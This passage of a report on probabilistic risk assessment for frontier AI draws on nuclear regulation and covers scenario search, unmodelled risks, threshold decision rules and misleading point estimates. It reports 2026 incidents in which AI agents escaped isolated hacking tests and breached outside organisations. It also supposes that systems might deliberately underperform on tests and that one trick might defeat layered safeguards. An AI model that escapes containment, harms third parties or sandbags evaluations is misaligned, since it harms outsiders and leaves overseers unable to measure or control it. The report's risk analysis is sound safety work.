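The company should also describe how it looked for scenarios. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks. In Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of PRA, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities and knowledge, what its tools and access let it do, and the areas of life it could affect. They then trace paths forward from the system and backward from the harm, instead of searching by known attacks. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a "systematic, but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios", so they chose a small set instead.

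With either approach, a reader needs to know who searched for scenarios, whether any of them came from outside the company, and how many new scenarios the last round produced. It also helps to know whether anyone looked for scenarios that span risk categories. Bensi and colleagues warn that nuclear analysts who study earthquakes, winds and floods separately may miss their combined effects. An AI company with separate teams for cyber and biological risk could similarly miss a scenario in which hackers steal a model and sell it to people who want a pathogen.

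A log of surprises records every event in testing or use that the risk model did not cover, with the date and any change the analysts made in response. Jackson and colleagues point out that near misses in AI are poorly documented. A log like this would record some of them. If the log is empty after a year of heavy use, it is more likely that nobody kept it than that the model covered everything that happened.

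Test records can also support a rough estimate of what remains unseen. Suppose testers have sorted 60 findings of bad behaviour into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind at 12/60, or 20 per cent, because 12 of the 60 findings are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 59.

The estimate is valid only if the findings are a random sample of what will turn up later, and they rarely are. Testers who share a checklist keep finding the same kinds, which lowers the estimate, while testers who earn a bonus for novelty leave out duplicates, which raises it. The estimate also depends on how findings are sorted into kinds, because merging the 12 single findings into six pairs would reduce it to zero. Even with a random sample, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points if six other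 kinds had turned up twice. The 20 per cent is a share of findings, not of harm, so the unseen kinds could be trivial or include the worst. The figure is most useful to a company that tests successive models in the same way and wants to know whether its search is getting more thorough.

### Whether to put a number on the unknown

Carpenter and colleagues explain that a probability for unimagined harms is hard to defend because assigning probabilities assumes that someone can list and describe the possible events. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is and mainly have to estimate how often it will happen. But many possible harms from frontier AI have never happened, and no one has thought of them. In that situation, they write, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

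Carpenter and colleagues propose shrinking the unknown part of the risk instead of estimating it directly. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. One group writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and the groups repeat the process to move events from the first category to the second. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. In their mathematical model, under its assumptions about costs, this process gives better-calibrated estimates than past events alone. It can also reduce exaggerated fears, because the details of a scenario limit how much probability people can reasonably give it.

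The cited precedent is weaker than the proposal. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, insurers must estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack that the government specifies in detail, including the street corner and the wind speed. But the quoted exercise does not require them to estimate the probability of the attack, which is harder to estimate than the losses.

The best argument for giving a number anyway is that leaving it out has the same effect as entering zero. A developer that compares 0.0054 with a threshold of 0.01 and approves a release acts as if the unmodelled risk were less than 0.0046. Readers can challenge a published leak of 1 per cent, but they may not notice an unstated zero. However, nobody has evidence for the number, and a company close to its threshold would be tempted to choose a leak that lets it pass. Readers may also mistake a published figure for a measurement,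 which would reduce the pressure to keep looking for unmodelled risks.

Each argument is right about a different kind of omission. If the model includes a scenario but misses some variants of it, past incidents offer some evidence about those variants, and a leak term is better than assuming zero. No such evidence exists for kinds of harm that nobody has described, so a company does better to publish how much room remains under the threshold and let readers judge whether the missing risk plausibly fits within it. With the bound for bribed employees included, the grid estimate passes only if everything else the analyst has missed adds less than 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or about one in 385 years.

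### Protection that does not depend on the list

The NRC relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring to guard against failure modes that nobody has recognised, because these can work even when the cause was never listed. A containment building, for example, holds back radioactive material whatever caused the core to melt. Drouin and colleagues list these three among five principles for a decision, along with an acceptable risk and compliance with current rules, so no decision rests on the risk estimate alone.

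The NRC expects monitoring even when the estimated risk is far below the threshold. Its reviewers check that the plant measures the right things, that the limits are reasonable, and that the owner would notice a decline in time to act. An AI company could apply the same test to its own monitoring by asking how long a new kind of misuse would continue before someone noticed. The company would also have to be able to respond, and although it can withdraw a model it hosts, it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

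Layers of protection only help with unknown causes if they fail for different reasons. If a company's refusal training, its content filter and its monitoring all depend on similar language models, one trick might defeat all three. Similarly, a safety margin in test scores does not protect against a harm that the tests don't measure.

### What the record says about omissions

Nuclear power has a long enough history to roughly check its risk estimates. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Severe accidents melted reactor cores at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The rate is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000, because three cores melted at Fukushima. A few smaller accidents, mostly at early plants, also melted some fuel, and counting them would raise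 the rate.

If the average frequency were 3 in 100,000 a year (the figure in one of Drouin and colleagues' examples), 20,000 reactor-years would produce 0.6 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 2 per cent. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the average would be two accidents and the chance of three or more about 32 per cent. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with the lower figure as a worldwide average, but not with the higher one. It is weaker evidence about any particular estimate, because American PRAs did not cover Soviet reactors and no American plant has had a core melt since Three Mile Island.

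An analyst can include the right scenario and still omit the most likely way for it to start. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Nuclear analysts already knew that losing all power was dangerous. As Bensi and colleagues recall, the Reactor Safety Study had found decades earlier that it could be one of the significant contributors to risk. The weak point in the analysis was the cause, a single natural event that disabled several layers of protection at several reactors at once.

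At Chernobyl, operators destroyed the reactor during a safety test for which they had disabled some of its protections. The AI incidents of 2026 also began during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a hacking test that was supposed to keep them isolated, according to METR's investigation the following month. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, the Anadolu Agency reported. In OpenAI's case, the outside company announced the attack several days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

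At least one earlier publication had named this kind of path. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues gave an attack by an AI agent as an example of the novel attacks their scenarios might miss. They expected such attacks to be a small part of the risk over a twelve-month period, and the incidents happened within that period. A few break-ins don't refute a claim about the share of total risk, but they show that attacks in the omitted category do happen. Because the omission was known, an analyst could have tried to bound the risk from it.

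SaferAI's method would have had trouble representing these incidents even if the analysts had included them. It starts from the number of human attackers, classified on a scale from hobbyists to national hacking agencies. When an agent attacks an outside company during a test, there is no human attacker, so the estimated risk would be zero however capable the agent was.

Readers checking whether a developer's earlier risk reports anticipated these incidents need to look for the specific path to harm. The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, so a report that follows the Code may well have a heading that seems to cover them. To anticipate them, the report would need a scenario in which the developer's own agent escapes from a test and harms somebody else, with estimates of how many such tests the developer runs and how often the isolation fails. If the report includes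 that scenario, the developer can use the incidents to revise both estimates. If it doesn't, the developer needs to add the incidents to the log of surprises and search its other internal work, such as training runs and automated research, for similar ways in which harm could start.

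## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a risk threshold

The power-grid developer will accept at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, but it hasn't said which figure from the analyst's distribution must meet that limit, so it could report either a pass or a failure from the same calculation. On the present evidence, the median of 0.002 attacks a year meets the limit, but the mean of 0.0143 (the 77th percentile) and the 95th percentile of 0.073 do not, and there is a 28 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds the limit.

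A range matters to decision-makers only if it could change what they do. NRC staff made this point at the NRC's *ACRS Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment Meeting* (2007), where advisers discussed a draft of the guidance by Drouin and colleagues. Gareth Parry, who co-wrote the draft, said uncertainties are only important when someone tries to use the results. The chairman, George Apostolakis, agreed that otherwise the analysis was "just an exercise". In reactor licensing, reviewers see the range, but the mean largely determines how they treat the application. The argument for that practice rests on premises that can fail for catastrophic AI harm.

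### How the NRC compares estimates with thresholds

The thresholds are in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers plant owners' requests to change a plant's licence. If a change would raise the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million a year, the NRC will consider it whatever the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year, the owner must reasonably show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 a year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower.

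Owners compare these limits with mean values because the NRC developed the limits with means in mind. Means are also practical because an owner can add the mean risks from fires, floods and equipment failures to get the mean total, which doesn't work with percentiles. Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the NRC's commissioners that the agency's safety goals implicitly account for uncertainty by using the mean. His staff wanted the policy to state that every safety decision must consider all types of uncertainty.

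The NRC describes the lines between its regions as "intentionally blurry", so an owner whose result is slightly over a limit can still argue for approval, for instance because part of the estimate is conservative. Only the NRC can grant such approval. Owners whose licence lets them approve changes themselves can't treat a limit as met if the calculated risk exceeds it, although they may send the case to the NRC. AI companies mostly approve their own releases, so the stricter rule for self-approved changes is the closer precedent for them.

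Drouin and colleagues sort applications into four regimes according to where the mean lies.

| Regime | Mean compared with the threshold | What NRC reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower by a factor of about ten or more | Accept a qualitative argument that the state-of-knowledge correlation doesn't matter; generally no audit |
| 2 | Lower by less than a factor of ten, but not close | Look harder at the findings of the model's peer review; an audit is unlikely |
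| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above | Expect compensating measures and a calculation of the correlation's effect; probably audit the model |
| 4 | Clearly above | Typically refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk; audit in more depth |

They also cover wide intervals. If the mean is in regime 2 and the 95th percentile is in regime 3, the staff treat the application as regime 2. After thirty more practice tasks with six successes, the grid estimate is in roughly this position, with a mean of 0.0054 and a 95th percentile of 0.016. The owner still has to supply the distribution, and the staff may use it and the key assumptions to decide whether to review the uncertainties in more depth. In regime 3, the staff may examine the distribution itself more closely.

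The mean is meant to address only parameter uncertainty. The NRC also expects plant owners to test alternative assumptions, and when the model omits something, one option is a stricter limit. If the result is close to a limit, the owner must also report the cumulative effect of earlier changes. AI companies could use a similar rule, since a developer that assesses each release separately might stay under the limit every time while total risk keeps rising.

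### The mean already depends on the width

Deciding on the mean still takes uncertainty into account, because the width of the distribution can change the mean. Suppose an analyst's median estimate is 0.0001 events a year and the distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Analysts often use this shape for the rates of rare events. The table shows how the mean changes when the width varies and the median stays fixed.

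| 95th percentile | Mean | Mean divided by median | Share of the mean from the highest 5% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the median | 0.00027 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 30 times the median | 0.00085 | 8.5 | 66% |
| 100 times the median | 0.0050 | 50 | 88% |

With a threshold of 0.001, the narrowest distribution passes, the middle one only just passes and the widest fails by a factor of five. If the 95th percentile were more than about 224 times the median, the mean would be higher still, and a rule based on the mean would be stricter than one based on the 95th percentile. Comparing the median with the threshold doesn't penalize a company for being more uncertain.

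The last column shows that the wider the distribution, the more the mean depends on its upper end, where the analyst usually has the least evidence.

### When the mean alone is enough

Deciding on the mean alone makes sense if harm adds up, so that two attacks are twice as bad as one; if the decision-maker believes the distribution; and if the decision either is one of many similar ones, so that errors average out, or can be reversed. Under these conditions, a rate known to be 0.0143 and an uncertain rate with a mean of 0.0143 lead to the same expected harm, and the decision-maker has no reason to treat them differently.

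Whether the harm from separate events can be added together depends on its size. Losses from online fraud spread over thousands of victims add up fairly well. But a second blackout while a region is still recovering from the first would probably do more damage than it would have done alone, and uncertainty about the rate makes such clusters more likely. If the rate is known to be 0.0143 a year, the chance of two or more attacks in ten years is 0.9 per cent. With the analyst's distribution, the average number of attacks is the same but the chance of two or more is 2.7 per cent, because a rate that is high in one year is high in every year. Adding harms together fails completely for a catastrophe that a society couldn't recover from, since the loss includes everything that would have come afterwards.

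The argument also requires the analyst to believe one particular distribution, which is hard to do. In the grid example, 44 per cent of the mean comes from the highest 5 per cent of the distribution, and three failed tasks provide almost no information about that part. Its shape depends mostly on the starting distribution, and another common choice of starting distribution gives a mean of 0.0078, below the threshold. An AI analyst may reasonably hold several distributions without knowing which one to trust, and a single mean would hide this.

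The NRC judges many requests from many plants, so an estimate that is too low for one may be offset by one that is too high for another. An AI company makes a few major releases a year and probably uses similar tests and experts for all of them, so its errors are likely to be in the same direction. Someone who accepts expected value as a guide to single choices doesn't need errors to offset each other over many decisions, but still has to ask whether the choice can wait.

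### Irreversible releases and the value of waiting

If a decision can wait, the width of the uncertainty range matters even when the mean stays the same. Suppose the true rate has a 75 per cent probability of being 0.002 attacks a year and a 25 per cent probability of being 0.05, which gives a mean of 0.014. Suppose also that the developer thinks the benefit of a year of public access would offset the harm of 0.02 attacks, and that three months of testing would reveal which rate is right. The table gives the average benefit minus the average harm over the year, measured in attacks.

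| Option | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 0.0060 |
| Test for three months, then release only if the rate is low | 0.0101 |
| Release now, learn the rate in three months, and withdraw if it is high | 0.0116 |

Waiting is much better than an irreversible release because it avoids the bad case and gives up three months' benefit. If the developer already knew that the rate was 0.014, waiting three months would gain nothing and reduce the benefit from 0.0060 to 0.0045. The mean is the same in both situations but the better decision is different, so a decision-maker who sees only the mean can't tell them apart.

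The third option looks best on the assumption that the developer learns as quickly from use as from tests. The developer would learn very little from attacks themselves, because even at the higher rate there is a 99 per cent chance that three months would pass without a successful one. It would have to watch for earlier signs, such as failed attempts or users who get past the safeguards. The NRC expects changes at a plant to be introduced more slowly and in phases when uncertainty is higher. An AI company can phase in a model it hosts by starting with a small group of users. If it publishes the weights, it can get this information only from tests beforehand.

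The example also leaves out two factors that can make waiting less useful. A competitor may release a similar model in the meantime, and then the delay prevents less harm than calculated. Testing is useful only if it can reveal the answer, which ordinary tests can't do if the AI system is deliberately underperforming.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Some people would treat an uncertain rate as worse than a known one even if the means were equal and waiting were impossible. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. One urn contains fifty red balls and fifty black ones, and another contains a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because red and black can't both be less than 50 per cent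 likely.

People disagree about whether a regulator should share this aversion. The arguments for it are that the probabilities in an AI risk model are partly guesses, the people exposed to the risk did not choose it, and a cautious rule gives some protection against an analyst's mistakes. But the aversion can favour an old system with a high, well-measured risk over a new one that is probably safer. It also gives companies a reason to publish narrower ranges than they believe are justified.

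*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats how to handle uncertainty as one of three value judgements in setting a threshold, along with how to balance harms against benefits and how much weight to give the cost of safeguards. The choice between the mean and the 95th percentile therefore belongs to whoever sets the threshold, not to the analyst. The paper considers regulators the most legitimate people to set thresholds, and argues that fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the statistic, because a company that has already seen the distribution can choose whichever figure passes.

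### Five decision rules on the same evidence

The table applies five rules to the grid example on the present evidence, after thirty more practice tasks with six successes, and after ninety more with eighteen successes. The limits in the third, fourth and fifth rules are only examples.

| Rule | Three failed tasks | Thirty more | Ninety more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean below 0.01 | 0.0143, fails | 0.0054, passes | 0.0045, passes |
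| 95th percentile below 0.01 | 0.073, fails | 0.016, fails | 0.0099, passes |
| At most a 20% chance of exceeding 0.01 | 28%, fails | 15%, passes | 5%, passes |
| Mean below a third of the threshold | 0.0143, fails | 0.0054, fails | 0.0045, fails |
| Threshold counts as reached unless the analyst is 99% sure it is not | 28%, reached | 15%, reached | 5%, reached |

All five rules use figures that fall as the tests accumulate. The median instead rises from 0.0020 to 0.0037 and then 0.0039, even though the success rate in the tests stays at 20 per cent. If a developer reported medians, its risk would look lowest when it had run the fewest tests.

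The second and third rules are the same test with different limits, because a 95th percentile below the threshold means the rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. This kind of rule encourages testing and is easy to explain, but it does not account for how far above the threshold the rate might be. If there is a 4 per cent chance of one attack a year and otherwise no risk, the 95th percentile is zero and the release passes, even though the mean is 0.04, four times the threshold. A rule based on the mean would block the release. An upper percentile is therefore better used alongside the mean than in place of it.

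The mean also limits the chance that the risk exceeds the threshold. If the mean is a tenth of the threshold, that chance is at most 10 per cent whatever the shape of the distribution, because a larger chance would by itself pull the mean above a tenth of the threshold. This helps to justify the light review in regime 1. If the mean is half the threshold, the limit rises to 50 per cent, so the interval matters much more for a result in regime 2.

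A fixed margin, as in the fourth rule, is simple and hard to manipulate after the fact, but it doesn't shrink as the estimate becomes more certain. Further testing would hardly help the grid developer, because even if the analyst knew that the success rate at each step was exactly 20 per cent, the estimate would be 0.004 attacks a year, which is above the limit of 0.0033. A margin makes more sense as an allowance for what the distribution leaves out, such as routes missing from the model. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin but doesn't set its size, so a company that follows it still has to say what the margin covers.

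### Thresholds that a company cannot rule out

The last rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and AI companies have already used versions of it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the threshold requiring these protections, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar choice in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

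On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI therefore restricted work on Astra about three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

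These decisions used capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues define as levels of ability at which a company considers additional safety measures necessary. The companies were unsure what a model could do, and did not claim to know how often it would cause harm. Acting on such doubts makes sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent. The ratio would be very different if the company's response were to cancel the model. The rule is easier to defend when doubt leads to better protection and more testing than when it leads to a permanent ban.

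The main fault of this rule is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. In the grid example, ninety more tasks would let the developer rule out a rate above the threshold with 95 per cent confidence but not with 99. A company that demanded certainty would count every model as over the threshold, so the threshold would not help it identify which models need more care. A looser standard can be too easy to meet. If the AI system had failed six more tasks in a row, the chance of exceeding the threshold would have dropped to 4 per cent, but a system that was deliberately underperforming would produce the same record. A company that uses this rule needs to say in advance what evidence would count as ruling the threshold out and how it would check that the tests measured the system's full capability.

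### Letting a threshold inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform release decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, by estimating the capability level at which risk would become unacceptable, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, companies could rely more on risk thresholds.

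This approach moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage. If every step in the grid example had a known success rate of 27 per cent, there would be 0.01 attacks a year, so the developer might set its capability threshold at 27 per cent of practice tasks. A system that passed six tasks out of 33 would score 18 per cent, below the threshold, but there would still be a 15 per cent chance that its true success rate was above 27 per cent. A threshold stated as a test score would also hide the doubts about attackers who try again and about practice tasks that are harder than real networks. The developer therefore has to record the range when it sets the capability threshold, as well as when it tests a model.

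NRC practice supports using risk estimates to inform decisions. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) distinguishes a risk-based decision, which rests solely on the numbers, from a risk-informed one, in which defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring help to deal with the uncertainty. AI companies have fewer such safeguards to rely on. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events, but that the opacity of AI systems makes strong guarantees difficult. In one arrangement they propose, independent experts audit the developer's risk model and a regulator compares the results with thresholds set in advance.

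If a threshold only informs a company's decision and no regulator is involved, the company can always find some other consideration that favours release. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that letting the threshold alone determine the decision makes it depend on an unreliable estimate and gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low one. They describe an intermediate solution from other industries, which is to set two thresholds. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside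 evaluators.

The width of the estimate can determine which release tier applies. The grid developer could refuse to release the system whenever the mean is above 0.01. If the mean is below 0.01 but the chance of exceeding it is more than 5 per cent, the developer could allow only a limited release that it can withdraw, notify its regulator and continue testing. If neither limit is exceeded, it could release the system with ordinary monitoring. After thirty more tasks, the estimate would be in the middle tier, with a mean of 0.0054 and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. Including the bound for bribed employees would raise the mean to 0.0074, which is still in the middle tier. But if attackers try each step twice, the mean is 0.0285 and the developer shouldn't release the system at all, so it needs evidence about how attackers behave before it can rely on the middle tier.

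## When a single number misleads

A developer that sorts releases into tiers uses the whole distribution, but most readers of a risk report remember only one number. An analyst can check before publication whether that number would mislead if quoted alone.

### Checking a point estimate

A "best estimate" may be a mean, a median or a most likely value, and the last two can make a threshold meant for means too easy to meet. In the power-grid example, which is an extreme case, the analyst's Beta(1,4) distribution for each step has a mean of 0.2 but a most likely value of zero. Multiplying the most likely values gives an estimate of zero attacks a year, while the same evidence gives a mean of 0.0143. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a best guess and treat it as the most likely value, so quoting those guesses directly in a report could lead to the same mistake.

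Averages also mislead when experts fall into two camps. Suppose three experts estimate 0.001 successful attacks a year because they think control systems are too unfamiliar for attackers to learn from an AI system, and three others estimate 0.03 because they think attackers can learn them that way. The ordinary average is 0.0155, above the threshold of 0.01. The geometric average, which analysts often prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is 0.0055, below the threshold. None of the six experts believes either figure. The median is no better, because a seventh expert would move it into one camp or the other. Reports should publish both camps' figures, their reasons and the evidence that could settle the disagreement, such as a trial in which novices use the AI system on a replica control system.

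A total can also combine estimates of very different quality. In the grid example, the total of 0.0074 attacks a year adds a mean of 0.0054 from the tested model to an upper bound of 0.002 for attacks with a bribed employee. A reader would conclude that bribery accounts for 27 per cent of the risk, although the realistic estimate for bribery was about half of one per cent of the tested model's mean. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines the estimates for every risk it assesses into one report card, which makes this problem hard to avoid. An analyst who adds such estimates can at least give separate subtotals for measurements, expert judgements and bounds.

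The last check is for harm with a heavy tail, where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues expect their own method to understate the total in such cases. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 attacks cost $1 million and the other costs $10 billion, so the true average is about $11 million. A record of 100 attacks has a 90 per cent chance of containing no $10 billion attack, in which case its average is $1 million. If it contains one, the average is about $101 million, so no record of that size can give an average near the true one. An analyst can test whether an estimate depends on an extreme case by removing the largest event or scenario and recalculating. If the result changes by a large factor, the extreme case should be described separately alongside the average.

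### When the argument behind the number may be wrong

Very small estimates have a further weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

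A report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, P(X | A). For example, suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if the argument were flawed, should put the total at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

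The same calculation applies to safeguards. Suppose the grid developer adds filters and monitoring, and the analyst argues that these cut the risk from 0.0143 successful attacks a year to 0.00001. If there is a 2 per cent chance that this argument fails and the safeguards do nothing, the rate is 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.0143, or about 0.0003. That is thirty times the published figure of 0.00001, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong. If the safeguards still stopped half the attacks when the argument failed, the rate would be about 0.00015. The developer still meets its threshold of 0.01 in either case, but it could not claim to meet a stricter limit of 0.0001, even though the published figure is a tenth of that limit.

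The published figure can be right within a factor of two only if the chance of a flaw in the argument is below about one in 1,400. Ord and colleagues collect evidence that few arguments are that reliable. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, though many were slips in rounding or copying that need not have changed a conclusion. People look for ways around AI safeguards, so a flaw in the argument for a safeguard is more likely to matter than one in a paper that nobody is trying to exploit.

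Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation, because they find the usual split between parameter and model uncertainty too crude. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A calculation error like this fits none of the three kinds of uncertainty in the nuclear guidance, because nobody thinks the wrong units are a defensible choice. It therefore needs its own row in the uncertainty register, listing the checks that other people have made.

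A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times the bound. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could be here to observe the alternative. When they corrected for this, they obtained an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion a year. Experts can miss a serious flaw in a high-stakes argument, but finding one does not mean that the danger was real.

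If a moderate risk estimate is wrong, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. Suppose the grid estimate of 0.0143 had a 2 per cent chance of resting on a bad argument, and the true rate in that case were 0.03. The combined estimate would be 0.0146, too small a change to matter. But if an estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, so nearly any alternative raises the total.

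A more serious objection is that someone usually has to make up P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Anyone who gives a far-fetched catastrophe a 1 per cent chance can make it outweigh every other concern. In its extreme form, the objection is that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world when neither choice has a plausible way of causing disaster. This reply does not cover cases in which a mechanism is conceivable but remote. For the Large Hadron Collider, they concede that there is very little basis for any value. Their reasoning is stronger for safeguards, because the developer already has an estimate of the risk without them and can use it for the case where they fail.

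Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and a reader should take the report at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The best remedy is a second, independent argument. If the grid developer had another argument for 0.00001, with its own 2 per cent chance of failing, both would fail 0.04 per cent of the time and the rate would be about 0.000016. If half the flaws that invalidate the first argument also invalidate the second, for instance because the same testers supplied the evidence for both, the rate is 0.00015. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence, each covering cases where the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues consider the combination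 much stronger than any one of them. They also suggest that one team estimate the risk while another tries to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism.

The analysis of black holes concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. Its co-author Michelangelo Mangano, however, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A calculation might give such a figure, but readers should not use it as the chance of the event.

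### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

The first large probabilistic risk assessment drew criticism for its headline numbers. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, directed by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Its executive summary compared the risk from a hundred reactors with everyday dangers and falling meteorites. The full study included ranges, but people quoted the comparisons.

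After criticism from outside scientists, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause, and some doubtful statistical methods. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and had encouraged people to misuse the study in arguments about whether reactors were safe enough. But the group thought event trees and fault trees were sound and wanted the NRC to use them more widely.

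In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and stopped treating the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, but it kept the method. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, at a time when regulators worried more about large pipe breaks. Its ranking of dangers was therefore a better guide than its total, and readers who had dismissed the whole study because of the total lost the ranking too.

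An AI developer could repeat this mistake even with a careful risk model if its press release is careless. The people who write the summary need the same rules as the people who run the model, including a ban on comparing a guess about AI risk with a well-measured risk such as lightning.

### How a range can mislead

The Reactor Safety Study shows that publishing a range is not enough. The ends of a range can have more digits than the evidence supports. On the present evidence, the 90 per cent range for the grid example runs from about 0.000001 to 0.073 attacks a year. If the analyst had started from Beta(0.5,0.5) instead of Beta(1,1), the upper end would be 0.044 and the lower end about one in ten billion. Three failed tasks are too little evidence to choose between those distributions, so "0.073" is false precision and the lower end is almost meaningless. An analyst could publish "up to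 roughly 0.04 to 0.07" and omit the lower end, which does not affect the decision.

A range may also cover only uncertainty in the model's parameters, leaving out uncertainty about its structure. After thirty more practice tasks, the grid model's 95th percentile is 0.016 attacks a year. If attackers get a second try at every step, the mean is 0.0285, well above the top of the range. SaferAI's published ranges have the same limitation, because all the variation in its simulation comes from uncertain parameters. A label such as "90 per cent range, assuming one try per step" prevents most of the confusion.

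A range can also be so wide that no experience would contradict it. If the true rate were 0.073 successful attacks a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 52 per cent. At the lower end of the range, it would be practically zero. Ten quiet years are compatible with the whole range, and one attack would rule out only the lower part. The width may honestly reflect what the analyst knows, but the analyst then needs to offer something else that could prove the model wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model on the smaller, more common events it also predicts. For fifty similar power grids, the model would predict 25 serious attempts and between 0.3 and 13 break-ins to company networks a year. If the records showed forty break-ins in a year, the model would be wrong, whether or not anyone had lost power.

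### Alternatives to a number

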